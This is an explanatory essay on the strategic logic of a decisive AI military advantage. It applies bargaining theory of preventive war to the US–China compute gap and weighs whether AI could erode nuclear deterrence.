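# Would a state that gains a decisive AI advantage reveal its intentions and negotiate afterwards, and why might its rivals resist?

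## What a decisive advantage is and where the AI rivalry stands

Several American companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call such systems powerful AI; other writers call them artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. Some strategists expect the first state with powerful AI to gain a military lead that no other state could counter, and they usually have the United States in mind. Some of them also expect or advise the leading state to make itself safe from attack, reveal its capabilities, and offer every other state a fair settlement. Whether that could work depends a good deal on what other states, especially China, do before the offer.

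One state might come close to building AI that could overturn the military balance. Its rivals would notice through spies, published results or the size of its data centres. The leading state would tell them that it means no harm and will negotiate once it is safely ahead. The rivals would then have to decide whether to wait. Waiting could leave them with no means to resist if the leading state was lying or later changed its mind, but acting at once would start a dangerous conflict with a state that may have meant what it said.

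Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, model this as a game with three moves. State A signals that its intentions are good. State B sees the signal and either fights or waits. If B waits, A gets its overwhelming advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. B loses *c* if it fights, a larger amount *V* if A exploits its advantage, and nothing if A holds back. If B puts the chance of exploitation at *p*, its expected loss from waiting is *pV*, so it waits only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. A government that thinks exploitation would be ten times as bad as a fight will therefore wait only if it puts the chance of exploitation at 10% or less. The model overstates the case for fighting because it assumes that a fight always ends A's bid, and no real attack is so sure to work. Even so, it shows how a leading state that is very probably harmless could still be attacked.

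### What counts as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant technological and other advantages great enough for their holder to take control of the world. Patell and Guest use a stricter definition, taken from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, under which the state can get the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and can keep that position indefinitely. A state that could dictate terms for only eighteen months before others caught up would not meet this definition. Its rivals would also have less to fear, because they would need to trust its assurances only for that period.

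Most military leads fall far short of either definition. A state with better drones, quicker intelligence analysis and stronger cyber units will win more of its disputes and get better terms in the ones it settles. Other states can still do it serious harm if it demands too much, and in time they copy its capabilities. The United States has held this kind of lead over most countries for decades.

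A state's AI advantage could be more than an ordinary lead but less than control of the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that an AI-designed "superweapon" might bring, according to whether rivals' nuclear deterrent survives. At the lower level, "subnuclear dominance", a state can subdue its adversaries in most contests, but their deterrent stays intact. The paper's examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, new kinds of electromagnetic pulse device, and next-generation drones. At the higher level, a "strategic monopoly", the deterrent fails, and a rival's survival would depend on what the leading state chose to do. AI might bring this about by making the ocean "transparent", so that missile submarines could no longer hide, by locating every mobile launcher on land, or by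 making possible a missile defence that stops any missiles that survive a first strike.

Only the monopoly is decisive in the strict sense. A state with subnuclear dominance could black out a rival's cities but might still not dare to overthrow its government, so long as the rival kept missiles that would survive an attack. Coates concludes that AI probably could not take that last protection away from a nuclear power. But a government can act on a fear even if it is mistaken, and Patell and Guest base their whole argument on this point. They call the extreme danger "trampling", meaning that the leading state uses its advantage to threaten another country's survival, and they think a government that expects to be trampled might risk nuclear war to prevent it.

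A rival would also have trouble telling which of the two levels the leading state was heading for. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence more as a way to speed up all later military innovation than as a weapon. A research system that designs drones this year could design a missile shield next year and look the same from outside the data centre. Patell and Guest note that a small initial lead might compound into a much larger one, since capable AI helps to build more capable AI. A rival that waits for clear proof of a strategic monopoly might therefore get it too late to act.

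### Attacking out of fear

A preventive attack uses force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. No Chinese attack was imminent, but American officials feared what China would be able to do years later.

A preemptive attack responds to a more immediate danger. One side strikes because it believes the other is about to. The usual textbook example is June 1967. Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, and Israel, expecting war, destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground.

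An attack on a leading state's AI project would normally be preventive, aimed at a future threat, and this makes it hard to talk a rival out of one. A government that fears an invasion tomorrow may calm down if the other side pulls back its tanks, but if it fears what an AI laboratory will be capable of in three years, the leading state has nothing comparable to withdraw, short of giving up the project.

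Two states can fall into a security dilemma even if neither wants conquest. The steps one takes for its own safety make the other less safe, and the other responds in kind. For example, a country might build a missile shield to protect its cities. Its neighbour sees that the shield would also let the country strike first without fearing retaliation, so it builds more missiles. The first country then takes those missiles as proof that it needed the shield. Powerful AI fits this pattern well because the same systems serve both defence and attack. Patell and Guest add that a frightened government may develop and deploy its own AI more recklessly to keep up.

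### The American lead in late 2026

As of late 2026, the United States leads China by months in AI models and by years in the chips that run them. Dan Wang estimated in *America and China*, a November essay in the Hoover Institution's online magazine Freedom Frequency, that the leading American laboratories were six to nine months ahead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also wrote that China could lag by up to nine months, pointing to export controls, the state of China's own chip technology, and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In April, the analyst Kyle Chan told a committee of the House of Representatives that the American lead was several months or more. His comparison relied on industry benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks for AI agents, which are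 at best an indirect guide to military strength.

The gap is wider in chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compared the leading Chinese and American designers of AI chips for the research group Epoch AI. They expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's flagship for the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing performance of Nvidia's B300. With a quarter of the chips and a seventh of the performance per chip, Huawei would produce roughly 25 times less computing power, or "compute". They also expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. American export controls keep the machines that print the densest circuits out of China, and Chinese substitutes will probably not be ready before the 2030s. Huawei is trying to compensate with larger chips and with systems that join 8,192 of them.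 It also plans to stack layers of circuitry in its Ascend chips from 2030, but Nvidia will reportedly do that in 2028.

The ratio between the two countries overall is smaller because it covers all the AI computing power available to each, not one company's output in one year. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates about nine times as much.

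Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how thinly China's share is spread. It is among the largest AI data centres in China, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. They worked mostly from satellite photographs, counting the cooling units on and around the buildings and calculating how much heat the units could remove to estimate the power available to the computers inside. They left out one of the campus's three zones because it had too little cooling for modern AI servers. They used blurred fan blades and a plume of vapour as evidence that buildings were running, and inferred which chips each building probably held from Huawei's sales four months before it opened.

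The estimate for Horinger was the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual yardstick, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range would give Horinger only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. The conversion into H100s is also rough. Cottier and Bye rate Huawei's older 910C chip at 0.76 of an H100, while Somala and Bye rate the newer Ascend 950 at only half of one, but an error of that size would not close the fourteenfold gap with Colossus 2. Growth at the site also seems unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the group's directory of data centres, projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. In their wider search, Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

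Electricity is the exception to the American lead. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a boom in Chinese power generation that could help narrow the gap, and Huawei is already drawing on it. A country with abundant power can make up for inefficient chips by running more of them, but it still has to obtain the chips. The US also leads in spending. Chan contrasted the $53 billion or more that Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

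None of this is close to a decisive advantage. Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the lead in models is hardly dependable, since China could erase much of it overnight by distilling American models, stealing their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or copying the methods behind them. American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. On this view the durable asset is compute, and it becomes more valuable as AI takes over more of the work of AI research, because a laboratory with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Research speed rises less than proportionally with compute, and Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute might give about 1.9 times the speed. Outside research, nine times the compute means roughly nine times as many AI workers in the economy or the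 armed forces, even if both sides' models are equally good.

A planner in Beijing could see these numbers as a reason for patience, because China lags by some months and theft might erase that lag. The planner could also conclude that waiting makes China's position worse, because its chip shortage will last until 2030 or beyond and research speed increasingly depends on chips. The second conclusion is the dangerous one, and it does not depend on the United States being anywhere near a strategic monopoly today.

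### Companies and the state

Governments own almost none of this capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading American models, SpaceX has Colossus 2, and Huawei owns the chips at Horinger. American compute is also divided among competitors. Parrack puts the ratio between one leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart at 3.5 to 1, well below the national ratio of 9 to 1. He also discusses the concern that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. Anyone who speaks of "the leading state" is therefore assuming that the state could get hold of what its companies have.

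Patell and Guest think the assumption is reasonable. The American government can buy capabilities from companies that remain independent, as it does with most weapons, and in 2025 the Defense Department made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government may also work more closely with the companies in future. Even if it keeps its distance, a rival may not believe that it has.

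There is some evidence on this last point. AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the world champion Ke Jie in 2017, at a summit in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported at the time that Ke was "shocked" by its play. In a 2025 study that Patell and Guest quote, Xiao found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power and treated what private firms could do as "an extension of state capabilities", even though DeepMind was a London laboratory with an American parent company and its program played a board game. These researchers' writings do not settle what the Chinese leadership believes. Still, researchers who drew that conclusion from a Go program are unlikely to draw a milder one from systems that find flaws in software or work for the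 Pentagon.

In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies hold a commanding lead in AI and another in which the Chinese Communist Party is competitive near the frontier. The company urged American policymakers to secure the lead by tightening controls on chips and disrupting distillation. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that a private firm was describing its work as part of a national contest.

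American analysts reason about China in the same way. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, says that the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector", and it treats the products of at least seven Chinese developers as a threat to national security. The two governments may well differ in how far they can direct their companies. But each side sees that difference only in its own favour, so it will reassure neither. It also complicates any American promise of restraint, because Washington would be making the promise on behalf of companies that it does not own but that Beijing assumes it controls.

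## Why promises made before a shift in power are hard to believe

Even if Washington sincerely promised restraint and could guarantee that its companies would comply, Beijing would still have a reason to doubt the promise. Political scientists identified that reason in the 1990s as part of the bargaining theory of war, which treats war as a failed negotiation.

### The deal both sides would prefer

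War kills people and destroys wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would end in. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

He imagined two players dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth an average of $50 minus $20, or $30, to each player. Both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. These splits make up the bargaining range. More generally, if state A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost A and B the shares *a* and *b* of the prize, both do better with any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The range is never empty as long as war costs something.

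Fearon gave three explanations of how rational states might still fail to reach a bargain they both prefer to war. One is that governments have private information about their own strength and resolve, and may bluff to get better terms. Just before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and a full explanation would have revealed the plan of attack.

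Another explanation for war is that some prizes, such as a throne, are impossible to divide. Fearon thought this the weakest of the three explanations, since states can usually pay each other or trade one issue against another. Powell (2006) went further in *War as a Commitment Problem*, arguing that two states that could not divide a province could still draw lots for it, with the same odds each would have in a war, and avoid the destruction of fighting. The only obstacle is that the loser of the draw might refuse to hand the province over.

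That obstacle is the commitment problem, Fearon's remaining explanation. Both sides prefer a deal to war, but one will later have reason to break the deal, and no higher authority can make it comply. Fearon used this to explain preventive war. Earlier writers had mostly taken it as obvious that a declining state might attack a rising one. Fearon asked why the rising state did not offer concessions to keep the peace, since it had every reason to avoid a war while it was still weak. His answer was that the rising state can demand more once it is stronger, whatever it promised before. The declining state may therefore attack even if it does not expect an invasion, because it fears the peacetime terms it would have to accept once the other side was stronger.

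German and Austrian leaders had this kind of fear in 1914, when Russia's army was growing. Russia might have liked to promise not to press too hard in the Balkans. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive policy there, which would have tempted Russia to pursue one whatever its earlier intentions. Fearon thought such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He did not think the fear was enough to cause the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

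Powell showed that a commitment problem can cause war even if each side knows everything about the other. He pointed out that in 1939, the more the British government learned about Hitler's aims, the less willing it was to satisfy them. If ignorance were the only cause of war, learning about an opponent should bring peace closer. In Powell's general condition for fighting, the rising state cannot credibly offer enough to keep the peace if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is everything there is to divide minus what each side could secure by fighting.

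### A worked example

A simple version of these models shows how large a shift would have to be. Two states share a prize worth 1 each year, which could stand for territory, trade or control over their own affairs. Both value next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole prize for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning, and the winner would keep the whole prize for good. The rival would lose 1 from the fighting whatever the outcome, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to it.

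If the rival waits, the most it can get this year is the entire prize, worth 1. From next year the balance of power is different, and the leading state will offer only enough to make a war not worth the rival's while. The rival's future is then worth whatever a war would be worth to it at that point. This cannot fall below 0, because the rival can always give in instead of fighting a hopeless war. If its later chance of winning is *q*, waiting is worth:

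1 + 0.9 × (10*q* − 1), or just 1 if a later war would be worth less than nothing.

If the rival's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.45, a later war is worth 3.5 and waiting is worth 1 + 3.15 = 4.15. Attacking now is worth only 4, so the rival does not attack. If its chance falls to 0.05, a later war is not worth fighting, so waiting is worth only 1 and the rival attacks now. Waiting and attacking are worth the same when the later chance is about 0.43.

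Fearon's own formula gives the same result. The rival attacks if 0.9 times the leading state's later chance of winning, minus the leading state's present chance, exceeds 0.01 (0.1 squared) times the rival's war cost. At the break-even point, both sides of this inequality equal 0.01.

A fall of seven points is small, but the exact figure depends on the assumption that the leading state takes everything it can in the later bargain. Powell's condition is based on the opposite assumption, that the leading state gives up the whole surplus and keeps only what it could win by fighting. If the leading state also loses 1 by going to war, the break-even point drops to about 0.23. The rival will then tolerate a much larger shift, but not a collapse to 0.05, because waiting would be worth only 2.35 to it, well below the 4 it would get by fighting now.

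The calculation depends on the size of the prize, the discount factor, the rival's chances of winning now and later, and the cost of war, but not on the leading state's sincerity today. In this model, the leading state keeps a promise to negotiate afterwards, but the result depends on how far the rival's chance of winning has fallen. If it has slipped to 0.45, the rival keeps 35% of the prize each year, and if it has fallen to 0.05, the rival keeps nothing. The rival is worried about its bargaining position when the talks begin, which a promise to hold talks does not improve.

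A real government might be kinder than the one in the model. Suppose the rival expects to get either half the prize for ever or nothing after the shift. If it were certain of getting half, waiting would be worth 5.5, so it will wait if it is at least two-thirds sure of that outcome. A promise's sincerity can therefore matter, but only by affecting what the rival believes about the people who will hold far more power after the shift, who may not be the people making the promise.

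States also usually face some outside pressure to keep their word, because others trade and cooperate less with a country that breaks its treaties. Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that a decisive strategic advantage would by definition remove this pressure, since no group of other states could punish the leading state for breaking earlier agreements. He thinks a country that alone built superintelligence would more likely than not gain such an advantage. A reader who had looked into the same question replied that the chance was below 10%, and that governments would probably be sceptical too. If the reader is right, the model still works, but the power shift is probably too small for it to apply.

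### Paying the rival early, or rising slowly

The model already allows the leading state to compensate its rival in advance, and the peaceful case depends on it. When the rival's chance falls to 0.45, the leading state has to give it at least 85% of this year's prize. If the leading state offers only an even split, waiting is worth just 3.65 to the rival, and it attacks. When the chance falls to 0.05, the leading state would have to give it 4, which is four times everything the two states have to divide this year.

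A rich state could pay its rivals in advance from wealth that is not in dispute. The United States, for example, could write off debts or build infrastructure abroad. But an advance payment reassures rivals only if they can keep it, and a state with a strategic monopoly could take most things back.

The speed of the shift matters more. Suppose the rival's chance falls from 0.5 to 0.05 over nine years, by five points a year. The leading state can then give the rival 85% of the prize in the first year, 80% in the second, and so on, and the rival would not do better by fighting in any year. The total shift is the same as in the case that led to war, but spreading it over nine years keeps the peace because the leading state can make concessions from several years' prizes.

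Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after a delay. In the example, if the rival's chance of winning falls by one percentage point a year and it expects a sudden collapse in the sixth year, it does better to accept payments until just before the collapse and then attack than to attack at once. A few peaceful years at the start of a power shift are therefore weak evidence that it will end without war.

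Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that if AI improved military power only gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage only if it brought a very fast or sudden leap in military power. So anyone who wants to race for that advantage is already assuming the kind of shift most likely to provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman see three reasons rivals might not attack: they do not understand what is at stake, they do not know about the project, or they think they can win the race themselves. But a project of that size probably could not be kept secret, they argue, and if rivals believe they can win, no one is assured of victory.

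In late 2026, American AI models lead by a matter of months, which looks more like a slow shift in power than a fast one. The shift would become fast if AI began to improve itself quickly, so that the state with more chips pulled away within a year or two.

Rivals will also be unsure what is coming, which makes waiting more attractive. Patell and Guest note that other governments may doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage at all, or that the United States is on course for one, and that they may expect any advantage to be temporary. Suppose a rival thinks its chance of winning will either fall to 0.05 next year or stay at 0.5. If it gets the whole prize this year, it will wait as long as it puts the risk of that fall at no more than about one in six. If it gets only its usual half, the limit drops to about 3%, so a leading state that offers nothing more can rely on its rival's doubts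 only if the rival thinks the fall very unlikely.

### Giving up some of the power

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) raised the most serious theoretical objection. Most models let states bargain over territory or money but treat military power as outside their control. Chadefaux let the two states in his model bargain over the sources of their power too. In this model, war never occurred, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. Giving up weapons can work even where a promise to be moderate later may be worthless, because a state cannot use battleships it has scrapped. Fearon had already mentioned this solution briefly.

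States have limited their own military power before. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul held the rebuilding of France's navy to two-thirds of the British fleet, so as not to frighten Britain into attacking. After the First World War the United States was building more and larger battleships than any other country, but it accepted limits under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux thinks such restraint is more common than the visible cases suggest, because governments that expect a hostile response often decide not to arm in the first place.

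In AI, compute is the obvious counterpart to battleships. Nobody can give back the knowledge of how to train a model, and Chadefaux accepts that knowledge, morale and experience are usually impossible to transfer, but he adds that they mostly matter in combination with material resources. A laboratory that knows how to build a powerful system still cannot do so without chips. The leading state could in principle sell chips to its rival, cap its own data centres, or combine the two until the expected shift was small enough.

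Chadefaux also found that war becomes possible again in his model when the source of power is also a source of wealth, because the sacrifice needed to prevent it may be more than the rising state will accept. His example was that China might not be willing to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. This limit is harder to get round with AI than with battleships, because a state loses little by scrapping a battleship in peacetime, while the chips that could train a military system also run ordinary businesses.

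Some sources of power, such as a country's first nuclear weapon, also cannot be divided into smaller parts. A finished superintelligent system might be another. The rival would stay frightened if the leading state kept the system to itself, but if the leading state gave the rival a copy, it might then have to trust the rival.

Third countries make such concessions harder, because any compute that the United States gave up to reassure China would also weaken it against Russia. Concessions can also anger voters and officials at home. When Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed another naval treaty in 1930, many on the right and in the army saw it as treason, and he became the target of an assassination attempt. American policy in 2026 is the opposite of Chadefaux's solution, since export controls are meant to keep the best chips out of China. A government could defend those controls for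 other reasons, but they increase the expected shift in power.

### When fighting would cost too much

A rival will also wait if war would be destructive enough. In the example, raising what the rival loses in a war from 1 to 4 makes fighting now worth 1, the same as waiting, even if the rival expects its chance of winning to collapse. A war that destroyed 40% of everything at stake would therefore be enough to keep the peace, and nuclear retaliation could destroy much more. But losses matter in proportion to the stakes, so a government that thinks its survival is in question may accept a war it would never fight over a border.

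Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have experience of it, and they are unsure that cyberattacks could stop an AI programme. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be especially likely if the other side's systems were evidently in an "intelligence explosion", with AI rapidly building better AI. They report that Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could easily defeat the countermeasures protecting a nuclear deterrent.

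The model also overstates the value of fighting because it assumes that a war settles the matter permanently, whereas an attack on data centres might only delay the leading state. Suppose the rival loses 1 by launching a raid, the same as it would in the model's war, and the raid preserves the present even split for three years, after which the rival loses everything. The raid is worth about 0.36 to the rival, less than the 0.5 it would get by doing nothing. A rival capable only of temporary sabotage therefore has a much weaker case for war than one that could end the leading state's programme, though sabotage that carried a smaller loss might still leave it better off.

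Waiting can also be expensive. Most models ignore the cost of staying armed, and Powell shows that a state may prefer war to paying for deterrence forever. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried about having to stay ready, indefinitely, to do the Soviet Union more damage than it could do to the United States. Eisenhower wrote that the cost would drive the country either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government", though he did not start the war he was considering. A rival that has to match every American advance in AI with inferior chips might face similar costs.

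### Rising powers that other states accommodated

Great powers have sometimes let others overtake them without a fight. The best-known case is Britain and the United States. In a treaty of 1901 Britain gave up its claim to share control of any canal across Central America, and in 1922 it accepted naval equality with the United States. Relations between the two countries were less friendly than they look in hindsight. Chadefaux quotes a July 1919 letter in which Edward House, President Wilson's adviser, wrote that these relations were coming to resemble those between Britain and Germany before the First World War.

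France faced a recovering Germany after 1945, and the two countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1951. This let the German economy grow while giving France early warning of any attempt to use that growth to rearm. The authority could not physically enforce its decisions, but it could levy fines and report violations. Chadefaux thinks the reporting was valuable in itself, because a persistent breach would have shown hostile intent.

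The historical evidence on how often shifts in power lead to war is mixed. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Simple counts of wars and peaceful transitions cannot settle how common the danger is, partly because states may avoid the shifts that would cause the most alarm. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a proper test also requires knowing how leaders expected the balance of power to change, while most data record only the power that states had.

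Still, the peaceful cases show that rising power does not lead to war by itself. Britain had decades to adjust to American growth and could expect to remain independent and well armed even when the United States was stronger. France helped run the industries it feared. A Chinese government that expected American AI to advance at a similarly gradual pace, or that had some control over the chips behind it, could reasonably accept the shift peacefully, as Britain and France did. If it expected to lose its means of defence within two or three years, it could learn little from either precedent about whether waiting was safe.

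## How far nuclear weapons limit what the leading state could do

China would have much less to fear from American AI if it could be sure that its nuclear weapons would still work. The United States could then achieve subnuclear dominance at most, not a strategic monopoly that would let it decide whether China survives.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. It depends more on how many warheads would survive than on how many a country owns. The United States spreads its weapons among submarines, bombers and missiles in hardened silos, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. As long as two countries could each do unacceptable damage after being attacked, neither can gain by striking first.

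AI might cancel this capability in two ways. It might let the leading state destroy or disable all of a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire, which strategists call a "splendid" first strike. It might also enable a defence that could stop nearly every weapon the rival launched.

### Fearon's case that deterrence will survive

James Fearon, whose 1995 article explained why a declining state might not trust a rising one, doubts that AI will do either. He gives his reasons in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND. He intends his argument to apply even to superintelligence, but he objects to assuming that such a system could do anything physics allows. If it could, he argues, no policy could protect anyone against it, and racing to build it would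 make little sense because people could not safely trust even their own government with it. He asks instead what a superintelligent system would still struggle to do.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment, and thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work as planned. If a rival has 200 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13%. A single surviving launcher could ruin the plan. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

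The attacker also could not test a first strike in advance. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run every day, but a first strike happens once, against an enemy who is trying to stop it. An AI system might estimate a 99% chance of success, but nobody would have real data to check the estimate. Malware would be hard to test too, because trying it on the enemy's real command network could look like the start of a war, and a copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's conclusion that it had found every Chinese nuclear weapon.

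A defender can make itself harder to predict by leaving some choices to chance. If a general chooses between plans of attack by tossing a coin in private, no attacker, however intelligent, can work out the choice beforehand without information about the toss. A defender can also deploy decoys, such as dummy trucks and recordings of submarines played underwater, which add to the number of targets the attacker must check or destroy. Many such measures are cheap and need no advanced AI, such as the netting over roads that Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention.

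Command systems are harder to protect, because leaders have to be able to reach their forces. Fearon suggests separating these systems from outside networks (air-gapping them) much more strictly than states do now. Some messages would still have to travel by radio, and for those he suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. The tables are the stronger protection, because extra computing power will not help an eavesdropper read a message if the sender uses each code only once. An attack on communications would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Some states have also prepared for losing contact. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, and Russia built a system called Perimeter to set off retaliation if its leaders were dead.

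Even a perfect missile shield would not end the danger, because nuclear weapons can be delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. A desperate state might try to smuggle weapons into the attacker's country in advance. Fearon also reports a colleague's suggestion that if AI made submarines detectable in the oceans, the great powers could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

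Fearon concedes that he has no answer to a system that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, though he thinks nuclear deterrence would then be among the lesser worries. Otherwise, he argues that no sensible leader could be sure enough of a first strike's success to try one, but he does not prove that a strike must fail.

### From a wrestling match to an auction

Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side can win even if it cares less about the dispute. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country whose army is losing can still raise that risk, so the outcome depends at least as much on how strongly each side cares as on the strength of its forces.

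For example, suppose each side counts a nuclear war as a loss of 100. A ruler who counts losing power as a loss of 50 would accept up to about a 50% risk of nuclear war to stay in power. A foreign government that would gain only 2 by removing him would accept a risk of at most about 2%, so it would give way first, even if it had a far larger economy and army.

Fearon's real example is North Korea. It has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely and have helped it resist American pressure to disarm. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output. If that advantage gives them so little influence, even explosive growth from AI might not let the leading state dictate terms to a nuclear power. As Fearon acknowledges, North Korea could also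 do terrible damage to nearby Seoul with conventional missiles, so the example does not isolate the effect of nuclear weapons. It also shows only that deterrence works against today's technology.

Strategists disagree about how much a state would gain by destroying most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. Most academic writers think that destroying 90% would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long followed the idea of damage limitation, that losing two cities is much less bad than losing twenty. On this view, a state that could limit its losses could also make more believable threats.

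The auction suggests that both views are partly right. Suppose the leading state and its rival both want an island worth 20 to the leading state and 30 to the rival. If each would lose 100 in a nuclear war, the leading state will accept a risk of war of up to 20% and the rival up to 30%, so the rival will keep the island. If a missile shield cuts the leading state's loss to 40, it will accept a risk of up to 50%, and the rival will give way. But the shield raises the risk the leading state would accept to overthrow the rival's ruler from 2% to only 5%, still far below the 50% the ruler would accept. An imperfect AI advantage could therefore win the leading state many disputes over issues such as territory or trade without giving it control over a nuclear rival's survival.

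### The case that a large AI lead could break it

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike is physically possible but has so far been too expensive. His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side buying interceptors will run out of money first. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for the leading country, while its rivals still paid the old price. The leader might then be able to afford enough satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate weapons with small warheads could also cut deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands,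 which might weaken the taboo against using them.

Missile defence is still far from reliable. The United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* If those chances are independent, firing four interceptors at a missile would stop it about 96% of the time. But 44 interceptors would then cover only eleven missiles, with a 37% chance that at least one of the eleven got through, even if the enemy used no decoys.

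Pimpale's own figures also make his conclusion less secure. A tenfold saving would cut the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile. In his example of a clearly economical shield, interceptors cost $100,000, which would take a hundredfold saving. Even a tenfold saving is ambitious. Research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80%. Pimpale expects large savings there too, because design and testing account for most of the price of many components, and he thinks military products have even more paperwork to automate. He may be right, but his forecast requires AI to change how factories work as well as automate office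 work.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are sceptical that AI will end deterrence, but they describe the conditions under which it could. The most important is that AI produces military advantages faster than other states can adapt. A rival could then pass through a "window of vulnerability" before its countermeasures were ready. Something like this happened in the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The advantage was never enough for a disarming strike, and it did not last.

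They also distinguish advances that rivals can see from those they can't. A country that fills the ocean with sensors or builds a huge missile shield gives its rivals years of warning. If it gets much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, they may not notice. Winter-Levy expects that armed forces would still need time to test such a system and change their plans around it, even if AI improved within weeks. But he does not claim to know how long, and both think governments should prepare for rapid progress even if they consider it unlikely.

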